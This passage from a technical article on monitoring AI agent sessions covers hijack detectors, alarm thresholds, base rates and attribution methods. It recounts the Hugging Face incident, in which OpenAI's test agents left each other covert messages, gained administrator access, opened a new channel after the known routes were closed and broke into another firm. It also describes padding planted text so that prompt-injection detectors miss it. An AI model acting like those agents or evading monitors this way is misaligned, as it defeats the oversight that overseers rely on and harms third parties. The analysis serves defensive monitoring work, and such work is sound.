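The billing team's new database tool would also cause problems for a trained detector. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding tool names from the detectors at test time. A classifier that used only behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of results, stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. Adding tool counts raised this to 0.879 when every tool was familiar but lowered it to 0.787 when none was. A recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 under the same change. The ranking of the three detectors had begun to reverse by the time about half the tool calls were unfamiliar.

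False alarms rose even more sharply. The recurrent network flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools were familiar and 74% when none were.

The problem arose because the recurrent network represents every unfamiliar tool with the same vector. The training data contained no unfamiliar tools, so training never set that vector to a useful value. Replacing a random 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely solved the problem. The AUROC with no familiar tools rose to 0.794, and the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

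An attacker could exploit some behavioural features, such as the length of tool results, because the attacker writes part of those results. The detectors had learned to treat short results as a sign of a hijack, probably because of how a language model had generated AgentDrift. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of hijacks caught from 77% to 3% for the classifier with tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the recurrent network. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent.

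### Moving to another benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark with mostly different tools. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same methods scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo contains patterns they can learn.

Some of those patterns are unrelated to hijacking. At least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its normal ones, so a search for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. On AgentDrift, the word-frequency detector relied partly on the token "2026", which appears in 74% of the normal training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. Its near-perfect score in the table above therefore reflects how the benchmark was made more than how hijacked agents behave.

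AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool results, so it can't be recognising attack phrases in those results. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096 with Llama. With Claude, it would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift.

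Detectors that learn only from normal runs also have this problem. Naagarajan and Streif warn that their reference data don't transfer cleanly between domains or remain valid when the agent changes, and recommend recalibrating for each deployment.

### Streaming trees

Advani, Pathak et al., and Yeh et al. all tested isolation forests, but none of the seven agent studies reports results for half-space trees or random cut forest. Neither method is among the eleven detectors that Abbasi et al. audited. Their audit was not a systematic review, so other studies may have tested these methods.

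The closest evidence is still the comparison by Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues on the Spark recordings. Most agent benchmarks can't be used to repeat that test because their runs are separate and have no meaningful order in time. A fair test of a streaming detector would need months of sessions from one working system, in chronological order, with labelled faults and the dates of any new tools or models.

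## From a score to an alarm

Anomaly scores rank sessions from most ordinary to most unusual. To turn the scores into alarms, a team also needs a threshold, and choosing one means deciding how many false alarms people have time to investigate. Someone then has to act on the real alarms. In June 2026, OpenAI staff received a real alarm and let the activity continue. Two weeks later, the company's agents broke into another firm's systems.

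### Choosing a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed quantile of past scores. The billing company could score last month's 5,000 sessions and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. If next month's sessions are similar, about 50 in 5,000 will raise an alarm. This method needs no labels, but it works badly if last month's data already contain many failures. If 60 runaway sessions had the highest scores, for example, the threshold would fall among them and ten would count as normal.

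An alert budget limits the number of alarms to what reviewers have time to read. If staff can read 10 sessions a day, they read the 10 with the highest scores. This makes the workload predictable, but staff read the same number of sessions however many leak data. If 40 sessions leak data in one day, at least 30 of them go unread. Staff also have to wait until the end of the day to know which sessions rank highest. To get alarms immediately, they can reuse a threshold from earlier days, but the number of alarms will then vary.

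A conformal threshold controls the false positive rate. The team sets aside n normal runs, called calibration runs, and compares the score of each new run with theirs:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose two of 99 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run. The new run's p-value is then 3/100, or 0.03. If none of them do, it is 1/100, or 0.01, which is the lowest p-value that 99 calibration runs can give. A team that wants to flag only runs with a p-value of 0.001 or less needs at least 999 calibration runs.

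The formula assumes that the calibration runs and new normal runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new normal run is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. Flagging every run with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore flags at most 5% of normal runs, whatever the detector or the distribution of its scores. The 1 in the numerator counts the new run itself. Without it, any run that scored above all the calibration runs would get a p-value of zero, even though 1% of normal runs score that high.

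This guarantee does not cover recall. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, but would flag only about 5% of the bad runs.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 99 runs and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so it depends on a single run, and the actual false positive rate has about a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. With 9,999 runs, the rate would almost certainly be between 0.7% and 1.3%. With that many runs, a conformal threshold is nearly identical to a fixed quantile of the same scores, so the formula matters most when calibration data are scarce.

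Exchangeability is easy to break. If the company calibrates on sessions from its own engineers and then offers the agent to customers, the customers' sessions may score higher for harmless reasons. Any later change in normal behaviour has the same effect. Another common mistake is to reuse the detector's reference data for calibration. With local outlier factor, for example, a reference vector that is scored again can be its own nearest neighbour. The calibration scores are then too low, so the threshold is also too low and new sessions raise too many alarms.

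Step-level detectors can also use conformal thresholds, but false alarms accumulate over a run. If each of 40 normal steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the run will raise at least one about a third of the time. Calibrating on the highest score in each run avoids this.

### Rare failures

A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of normal sessions would score at least as high, not that the session is 99% likely to be bad. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad.

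Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Sessions | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%. Reading all the alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. Bad sessions are 200 times rarer here than in the earlier example based on Abbasi and colleagues' detectors.

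Even with 100% recall, precision would be only 1%. Halving the false positive rate without changing recall would nearly double precision, to 1.8%. For half the alarms to be real at that same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, and a conformal threshold that strict needs more than 11,000 calibration runs. In practice, raising the threshold that far would also lower recall.

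### A second check

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check each flagged session again. Suppose the detector above reads agent traces, and the company then compares every flagged session with its firewall's record of outgoing connections. The firewall check also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

If the two checks make their errors independently, the firewall check confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but the company misses 19 bad sessions instead of 10. Raising an alarm when either check flags a session would catch 99 bad sessions, but nearly 20,000 false alarms would reduce precision to 0.5%.

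Independence here means that a normal session that sets off the trace detector is no more likely than any other normal session to set off the firewall check. The table covers cases where it is more likely, and every row has 81 real alarms.

| Share of the trace detector's false alarms that the second check also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
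| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Checks that share data are rarely independent. For example, the first session to use the billing team's new database tool has unusual tool counts, an unusual sequence of tools and unusual text. Three detectors that use the same trace could all flag the session for this one harmless reason. They could also all miss the same activity, such as shell commands whose text the trace leaves out. Using different scoring methods doesn't seem to be enough to make detectors independent, since EleutherAI's detectors agreed closely when they used the same activations.

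A team can measure part of this problem without any examples of bad sessions, by checking what percentage of the normal sessions flagged by the trace detector are also flagged by the other check. If that figure is 50% rather than 1%, the second check adds very little.

### Adding up weak signals

The arithmetic above treats each session separately, but an attack can also consist of many slightly unusual events, none of which deserves an alarm by itself. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of normal events and one account produces 200 events in an hour. A normal account would have about two flags. If the events were independent, it would have 12 or more flags in about one such hour in a million.

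Events from one account usually aren't independent, since a new tool could make all 200 look odd in the same way. Calibrating on whole hours of normal activity is therefore safer, because it shows how many flags accounts actually collect. Grouping flags by account is a form of what security teams call correlation. It is part of triage, which means sorting alarms by how urgently they need review.

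### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Triage was central to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test they were taking.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its anomaly detection pipeline uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry. Correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. This is a success for the method, but the disclosure doesn't include the time of the first signal or the number of false alarms, so readers can't calculate the pipeline's detection delay or precision from it.

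Later accounts are less flattering. Hugging Face released a longer technical report on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, says that several layers of the security system produced signals, but that nobody raised their severity and the signals were not correlated during the attack. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces passages from the report that describe thousands of low-signal events spread over several systems, with the few successful actions hidden among thousands of failed ones.

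SANS, which sells security training, gives a similar account based on a debrief by a company it doesn't name. In that account, alerts came in over a weekend at the wrong severity, and nobody on call received a page. SANS presents this as a scenario that could happen to its readers, so it is weak evidence about the details. The weekend timing does fit, since by noze's count 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on Saturday 11 July.

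The accounts are compatible if correlation did reveal the intrusion, but late. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since announced that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which also suggests that the response was delayed. If this reading is right, the individual detectors worked, and the weak point was turning many minor alerts into one urgent alarm.

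### What OpenAI did with its alerts

OpenAI published its own technical report in August. It describes four occasions when staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong.

| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for open network connections, in the research environment | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
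| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after an internal software service failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and revoked their credentials |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June was correct, and responders diagnosed it correctly. They traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using the software service to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but it was plausibly because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. The anomaly was contextual, because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research environment.

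OpenAI acted on 5 July but treated the problem mainly as a compromised service. It closed the routes that the agents had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at the time of the message board or the importance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but that information hadn't reached the people who could have ordered a broader response.

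The report's list of key events includes no alerts between 5 and 19 July, a period that covers the whole intrusion into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected its data.

The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's responders to a set of Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. An anomaly detector had prompted the investigation, but the two companies established what had happened by comparing evidence.

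### Failing to detect and failing to act

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are separate failures with different remedies. OpenAI detected the activity on 27 June but didn't act on it, and from 11 to 13 July, as far as its report shows, it didn't detect the intrusion.

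Better sensors or a lower threshold might have helped from 11 to 13 July, but they would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the alarm had already reached someone who could interpret it. A lower threshold could even have made matters worse by adding false alarms, since people who find one real alarm in 112 may learn to dismiss them all. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff handled, so there is no evidence that they were overloaded in this way.

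The recall that researchers usually report measures only detection. If a detector catches 90% of bad sessions and staff act on half of the resulting alarms, the company stops 45% of the bad sessions.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents found a new way to leave each other messages on 8 July, the day after OpenAI resumed its evaluations with the known routes closed. OpenAI says only that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

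### The new alerting rules

OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would be expected to stop a similar run unless they could show that it was harmless. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's report, staff still make that decision. Software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page is still in development.

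Base rates determine how much disruption such a rule causes. Pausing is worthwhile on average if the alarm's precision multiplied by the harm a pause would prevent is greater than the disruption from the pause. The harm must be at least 112 times the disruption at a precision of 0.9%, but only a little over twice the disruption at the 45% precision from two independent checks. A rule that pauses work by default is therefore practical only if severe alerts are rarely false.

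Tripwires can provide alarms of that quality. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a password that no legitimate process has reason to use. Suppose one catches 30 of the 100 bad sessions in the earlier example, and one normal session touches it by accident. Its recall is only 30%, but its precision is 30/31, or 97%. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research environment, and according to SANS, the defenders in the debrief admitted that they should have had some. SANS argues that automated attackers are especially likely to trigger tripwires because they try everything quickly. This is reasonable, but SANS offers no measurements.

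OpenAI is also expanding its use of monitors that read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. It says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, about a system it improved after studying the incident, and doesn't report how often the same system would page someone about a harmless run. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim either. Redwood Research, which examined the agents' behaviour with the evaluation group METR, left OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes out of its review. The claim also covers only detection, and an extra day's warning would have helped only if the people on call had responded differently from those who had two weeks' warning in June.

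## Whether a score can be attributed to individual features

A person who receives an alarm usually wants to know what set it off. Suppose the password for the billing company's test database expires overnight. The coding agent keeps trying to connect, so its next session has 90 tool calls, 60% of which fail, and an anomaly score of 0.80. The person on call could ask three different questions:

- Which features raised the score? The number of calls and the share that failed.
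- Which change would lower the score? Fewer calls, or fewer failures.
- What caused the behaviour? The expired password.

Attribution divides an anomaly score among the features that produced it, so at most it can show which features raised the score. It can't assign any of the score to the out-of-date password, because the password isn't a feature. A change that lowers the score also may not fix the problem. If the agent gave up after five calls, the session would look more ordinary, but the password would still be out of date. *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests* (Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that widely used attribution methods don't inherently provide causal insight.

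### Dividing the score of one tree

Half-space trees are the simplest case. In one tree, a new session's score is the number of reference sessions in its leaf times 2^depth, and a low score means an anomaly. Suppose 250 reference sessions start at the root. The root splits on the number of calls, and 100 of the reference sessions go the same way as the new session. The next node splits on the share of failed calls, which leaves 10 reference sessions in the new session's leaf. The score is 10 × 2², or 40.

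If the reference sessions were spread evenly over the tree's working range, each split would halve the count and the score would stay at 250. Each split therefore multiplies the score by:

2 × child count / parent count

The split on calls multiplies it by 0.8, and the split on failures by 0.2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log2(40/250) = log2(0.8) + log2(0.2) = −0.32 − 2.32 = −2.64

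The share of failed calls accounts for 88% of the drop and the number of calls for the rest, with nothing left over.

This division is exact, but it depends on the order of the splits. If another tree makes the same two splits in the opposite order, and 20 of the 250 sessions have a high share of failures, the split on failures adds log2(2 × 20/250), or −2.64, and the split on calls adds log2(2 × 10/20), which is 0. The session reaches the same region with the same score, but the number of calls gets no credit.

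Using many trees evens out the order but makes the attribution inexact, because the detector adds the trees' scores and not their logarithms. Suppose a session scores 40 in one tree and 400 in another, for a total of 440. The splits account for log2(40) and log2(400), which add up to the logarithm of 16,000, the product of the scores rather than their sum. The tree in which the session looked normal supplies 91% of the total but gets only half the weight when the splits are averaged. An empty leaf causes a worse problem because its score is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Switching to a detector that adds logarithms would make the attribution exact again, but that detector might rank sessions differently.

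### Isolation forests

Kartha, Gautrais and Vercruyssen (2021), in *Why Are You Weird?*, arrived at the same formula for isolation forests, with the sign reversed. Each split on the observation's path adds log2(parent count / child count) − 1 to the total for the feature it splits on. A split that halves the data adds nothing. In a node of 256 points, a split that isolates the observation adds 7, and one that removes a single other point subtracts 0.99. The totals over all the trees form what they call the explanation vector.

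*Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020) proposed an earlier method, Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance (DIFFI). It gives every split on an observation's path the same credit, 1/h − 1/h_max, where h is the path's length and h_max is the tree's depth limit. Splits on shorter paths get more credit, and splits on a path that reaches the limit get none. DIFFI then divides each feature's total credit by the number of times the observation's paths split on that feature.

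A third method, from Gangler, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies*, measures how much each split changes the expected path length. Before the split, an observation among n points has an expected c(n) splits to go, where c is the average path length in isolation forest's formula. The split's contribution is:

1 − c(parent count) + c(child count)

The table applies all three formulas to a tree with 256 points and a depth limit of 8, in which two splits isolate the expired-password session.

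| Split | Explanation vector | DIFFI | Signature, before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls, from 256 points to 200 | −0.64 | 0.375 | 0.51 |
| Share of failed calls, from 200 points to 1 | 6.64 | 0.375 | −8.76 |

DIFFI gives the two features equal importance, although the split on calls barely changed the expected path length. The other two methods attribute the score to the failures, with opposite signs because a negative signature means a shorter path. In this tree, the signature accounts exactly for the session's path length. The expected path length at the root is 10.25, and 10.25 + 0.51 − 8.76 = 2, the number of splits the session went through.

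This exactness could hold for a whole isolation forest, unlike for half-space trees, because the detector averages path lengths before it computes the score. But Gangler and colleagues divide each feature's total by the number of times the feature appeared on the paths, not by the number of trees. If a feature appears once in each of 10 trees out of 100 and shortens the path by 8 splits each time, its share of the average path length is −0.8, but its signature is −8. The adjustment is sensible for ranking, since isolation forest picks features at random and a feature shouldn't get more credit because it happened to be picked more often. However, it means a signature can't be read as a percentage of the score.

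Signatures were informative on 2,485 spectra of supernovae (exploding stars). Each spectrum has 289 brightness measurements and 289 estimates of their uncertainty, and the forest used all 578 as features. The signature of the most anomalous spectrum showed that the forest had isolated it by its uncertainty estimates. Without the signature, an astronomer would naturally assume that noise in the brightness had raised the score, because the spectrum looked very noisy.

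Gangler and colleagues also sorted the top 10% of anomalies into five clusters by signature. Four clusters resembled the signature of noise, which left an expert 39 of 232 spectra to read. They count this as a sixfold speedup, but it holds only if the noisy clusters contain nothing of interest, which they didn't report checking. The approach would suit a team with too many alarms. If 200 sessions have nearly the same attribution because they all use the new database tool, someone could read a few of them and deal with the rest together.

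### Splits that combine features

An oblique split uses a weighted sum of features, so the credit for it has to be divided among them. Arcudi and colleagues proposed a method for this called ExIFFI (Extended Isolation Forest Feature Importance). *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues, 2025) describes the credit at each node as depending on the features' weights in the split, and as larger when the split is uneven and the observation lands on the smaller side.

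*Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) extends the idea to splits of any shape. It measures how quickly the splitting function changes with each feature at the observation, squares those rates and scales them to add up to 1. For a straight cut, the rates are the features' weights, so a split on 0.6 × calls − 0.8 × errors would give 36% of its credit to calls and 64% to errors.

Those percentages can mislead if the features have different ranges. If sessions have up to 100 calls and up to 5 errors, the calls term varies by 60 and the errors term by only 4. The split then depends almost entirely on calls, yet errors get most of the credit. Rescaling the features before building the forest avoids this.

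Attribution also depends on how engineers set up the forest. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes drawing the splits so that the forest is more sensitive to chosen features. In its example, one or a few splits isolate points with extreme values of x, while points with extreme values of y need many splits or are never isolated. If most of such a forest's alarms were attributed to x, that would be partly because someone had chosen to make it more sensitive to x.

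### Random cut forest

The usual way to divide a random cut forest's displacement score among features is to measure how far, along each feature, the observation lies outside the bounding box around the other points.

Suppose the other sessions at the root have between 5 and 60 calls and between 0% and 40% failures, and the features are scaled so that 100 calls and 100% failures both equal 1. The expired-password session, with 90 calls and 60% failures, extends the box by 0.30 on calls and 0.20 on failures. The enlarged box has ranges of 0.85 and 0.60, totaling 1.45. The probability that a random cut separates the session from all the others is 0.30/1.45 (about 21%) on calls and 0.20/1.45 (about 14%) on failures. Calls therefore get 60% of the displacement at the root and failures get 40%. In the remaining 66% of cases, the session moves down a level, where the same calculation applies to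 a smaller box.

Using these probabilities is better than crediting whichever feature the tree happened to cut on, because the result depends less on chance. But the attribution is sensitive to units, as the forest is, so a duration in milliseconds would get nearly all the credit.

Collusive displacement takes more care to attribute because it uses only the largest ratio on the path. For the two almost identical sessions that both leaked data, the useful comparison is one level above the leaves, where the pair separates from all the other sessions. Dividing the displacement among features at the leaf would highlight whatever trivial difference distinguishes one leak from the other.

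An odd combination of ordinary values causes a different problem. In the earlier example, two features nearly always rise and fall together, and the point (1.5, −1.5) lies inside the root's box on both, so neither gets any credit there. After the tree cuts the first feature at 1, most of the remaining points have positive values on the second, so −1.5 is unusual among them. The second feature then gets all the credit, but the first would have got it if the tree had cut the second feature first.

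### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the best-known version for machine learning, works with any detector because it needs only the scores. It scores versions of the observation in which some features keep their real values and the others take baseline values, such as those of a typical session. For the expired-password session, the results might be:

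| Features with their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.45 |
| Number of calls | 0.50 |
| Share of failed calls | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.80 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in the score when that feature takes its real value, over every order of adding the features. The number of calls raises the score by 0.05 if it is added first and by 0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The share of failures raises the score by 0.10 if added first and by 0.30 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.35, the full increase in the score from 0.45 to 0.80.

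On its own, the number of calls raises the score by 0.05, and the share of failures raises it by 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when both features have their real values, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each, for totals of 0.15 and 0.20. Long sessions are common at the company, and so are short sessions with one failed call out of two, but long sessions in which most calls fail are very rare. A reader who sees only the two totals would wrongly conclude that the number of calls and the share of failures were each unusual on their own.

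One remedy is to report the joint part separately, for example 0.05 for the first feature, 0.10 for the second and 0.20 for the combination. But 20 features have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Ceschin and colleagues keep some information about combinations by turning the whole forest into a graph that links each test to the tests that tend to follow it. The graph describes how the forest separates anomalies in general, but not why a particular session raised an alarm.

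Shapley values also don't show which change would lower the score enough to clear an alarm. Changing only the number of calls to a typical value would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.55, and changing only the share of failures would lower it to 0.50. Both drops are larger than the corresponding Shapley values. If the alarm threshold were 0.52, only the change in failures would clear the alarm, and the person on call would have to rescore the altered session to learn this.

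### Correlated features and baselines

Replacing one feature at a time can create observations that would never occur. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the ordinary point (1.5, 1.5) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.4. Resetting the second feature to its average of 0 gives the point (1.5, 0), whose squared distance is 11.8. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of a rise of 11.8 and a fall of 9.5, or about 1.2. This value looks harmless, but it depends on the score of a point that should rarely occur.

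Carletti and colleagues make this objection to methods that alter the inputs, and add that such methods often assume the features are independent. One fix is to fill in the missing feature with a value that fits the others, such as the token count that usually goes with 90 calls. That requires a good model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model end up in the explanation.

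Methods that follow the tree paths don't create artificial observations, but they still split the attribution among correlated features. Suppose five features, such as call count, token count and duration, all roughly measure session length. If length accounts for 0.30 of the score and the five features share it equally, each gets 0.06. A failure rate that accounts for 0.10 would rank first, although length contributed three times as much. Engineers can avoid this by grouping related features and attributing the score to the group.

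The choice of baseline can change how much of a score is attributed to a feature. Suppose a session on release work has 41 calls. The number of calls could account for most of its anomaly score if the baseline is all sessions, where 18 is typical, but it would account for almost none if the baseline is other release sessions, where 40 is typical. Both attributions are correct because they compare the session with different things, so an explanation is incomplete unless it names its baseline.

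The tree methods also have a baseline, the reference data used to build the trees, although nobody chooses it explicitly. Its contents affect how good the explanations are. Kartha and colleagues tested this on two clusters of points. When the forest's training data included anomalies, the explanation vector identified the right feature nearly everywhere. When the training data had no anomalies, the vector was right mostly near the clusters, because the trees make no cuts in the empty space beyond them. The explanations also weighted the features more evenly for points that weren't in the training data, which made them less specific. A detector built on trusted sessions and applied to new ones has both disadvantages.

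### Features without names

Attributions are harder to use when the detector's inputs are activations, because the coordinates, unlike the features discussed so far, have no names. An attribution might show that coordinate 812 contributed 0.3 to the score, which gives the person on call nothing to investigate. The score can also be spread across too many coordinates to rank them usefully. If an unusual prompt shifts all 4,096 coordinates equally, each accounts for about 0.02% of the score, and a list of the top ten would be mostly noise. The dimensions of a text embedding have the same problems.

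An engineer can attribute the score to parts of the input instead of to individual coordinates. For example, they could delete each sentence of a flagged email in turn, run the rest through the model and see which deletion lowers the score most. The result is a sentence that a person can read. But deleting text can itself produce an unusual email, much as resetting one of several correlated features can produce an unusual combination of values.

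With a sparse autoencoder, a score could be attributed to a named feature, such as "citations" or "Arabic text", instead of a coordinate. Researchers name a feature by looking at inputs that activate it, which doesn't tell them about similar inputs that fail to. To measure those failures, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature.

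Most features activated on more than half of the new texts. In an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the originals don't explain these failures. Human raters considered 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

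The 6% probably understates the problem for anomaly detection. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and dropped nearly 80% of them, in part because they could evaluate only features that activated on at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens. A rare anomaly may well depend on features that activate less often than that. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got wider, so adding features to cover rare concepts may make the features less dependable.

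An unreliable feature is most misleading when it fails to activate. Suppose a feature labelled "passwords" contributes nothing to a flagged prompt's anomaly score. The prompt might still be about passwords, because a more specific feature, such as one for database logins, can activate in place of the general one. In that case, someone who treats the attribution as a complete list of what was unusual would wrongly rule out passwords as the explanation.

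Feature names fit unfamiliar or degraded images less well than ordinary ones. Karmacharya and colleagues found this in the image experiments described earlier, where they had GPT-5.5 name each feature from the 25 training images that activated it most strongly, then checked whether the names of a new image's active features matched the picture. This is to be expected, since every name came from ordinary images, but it means the names are least accurate on the inputs that most need explaining. Named features are still a big improvement on labels like "coordinate 812", as long as people treat the names as suggestions and check them against the input.

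### Comparing explanations with known answers

Testing an explanation requires knowing which features made a point anomalous, so most researchers create the anomalies themselves. Carletti and colleagues built a dataset with two relevant features and four of random noise, then generated 300 anomalies that were extreme on one or both of the relevant features. For every anomaly that the isolation forest detected, DIFFI and SHAP both ranked the extreme feature or features highest.

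Kartha and colleagues took normal examples from six real datasets with between 10 and 166 features, raised some features to three times the highest value in the data, and checked whether the explanation changed for those features alone. The explanation vector was about as accurate as SHAP and at least as accurate as DIFFI. It took about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per example, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for SHAP.

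These are easy tests, because each altered feature is extreme by itself. Neither experiment includes the hard case, a rare combination of ordinary values. The experiments therefore show that the path-based methods can find an extreme value, but a team could often do almost as well by listing the features furthest from their averages.

Expert knowledge can supply the right answer for real anomalies, though less reliably. In another of Carletti and colleagues' experiments, a forest trained mostly on window glass flagged 28 of 29 samples of headlamp glass. Barium and aluminium distinguish headlamp glass for known reasons, and DIFFI ranked those two highest in most cases. SHAP also put barium first but usually put magnesium second. Carletti and colleagues count this against SHAP, but an attribution is supposed to show what raised the forest's score, and the forest may have relied on magnesium.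 The test can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a correct explanation of a detector that used an unexpected feature.

Arcudi and colleagues evaluate explanations with feature selection instead of expert knowledge. If an explanation ranks the features well, a detector should keep working with only the top ones and do badly with only the bottom ones. ExIFFI performed best on 8 of 11 real datasets. This shows that its rankings are useful across a dataset, but gives little evidence of whether the explanation of any single alarm is right.

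*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. Its benchmark consists of 215 recordings of storage clusters run by the company Scality, each about 18 hours long, with 171 metrics measured every minute. The cause of each anomaly is known because engineers cut off disks, disconnected servers or killed software processes at chosen times. They then labelled the metrics that belong to the parts they had disrupted.

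One study compared 18 detectors and selected three good ones of different types. One reconstructs its input, one predicts the next values, and one groups similar stretches of data. The study then ranked the metrics by how much each contributed to the anomaly score. The detectors were good at detecting anomalies, but the rankings were barely distinguishable from random ones.

The results were worst for disk failures, which affected between 4 and 12 metrics on average, and best for simultaneous failures of several software processes, which affected about 140. This pattern isn't encouraging, because a metric picked at random would be correct 82% of the time with 140 affected metrics and about 2% of the time with 4. The explanations could have saved the most work on disk failures, where few metrics were affected, but they helped least there.

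None of the three detectors uses trees, so the benchmark doesn't test the path-based methods directly. Its labels also mark the parts that engineers attacked, which may not be the parts the detector reacted to. For example, a disconnected server soon changes the traffic on every other machine. An attribution could correctly identify that traffic as what the detector reacted to and still score poorly. The low results may therefore include both wrong attributions and correct attributions of these indirect effects. The difference hardly matters to the person on call, because the list points to the wrong component either way.

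Asking a language model to find the affected part didn't work either. Stanzione and colleagues gave five models each recording as plots, summary statistics or a written description. On average, the models correctly named an affected metric only 1% to 2% of the time. Telling them there was an anomaly raised this by about 7 percentage points. Each model had only one call and no tools, so an agent that could query the data might do much better.

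### Explaining scores in a stream

A streaming detector has to explain each alarm with trees that keep changing. Paupério and colleagues did this for the online isolation forest that monitored the loom. For each new observation, their system works like this:

1. Pick one feature and choose 20 evenly spaced values between its current minimum and maximum.
2. Score the observation with each of those values, keeping the other features fixed, and draw the results as a curve.
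3. Update a running average of the feature's curves, in which older observations count for less and less.
4. Compute the feature's importance from how far individual curves are from that average.

For the expired-password session, the curve for the number of calls would show how far that number would have to fall before the score looked normal. This method comes closer than the others to showing which change would lower the score, but only for one feature at a time. The curve also includes values that don't fit the other features. Paupério and colleagues warn that the curves can be biased where data are sparse, which is where anomalies usually lie.

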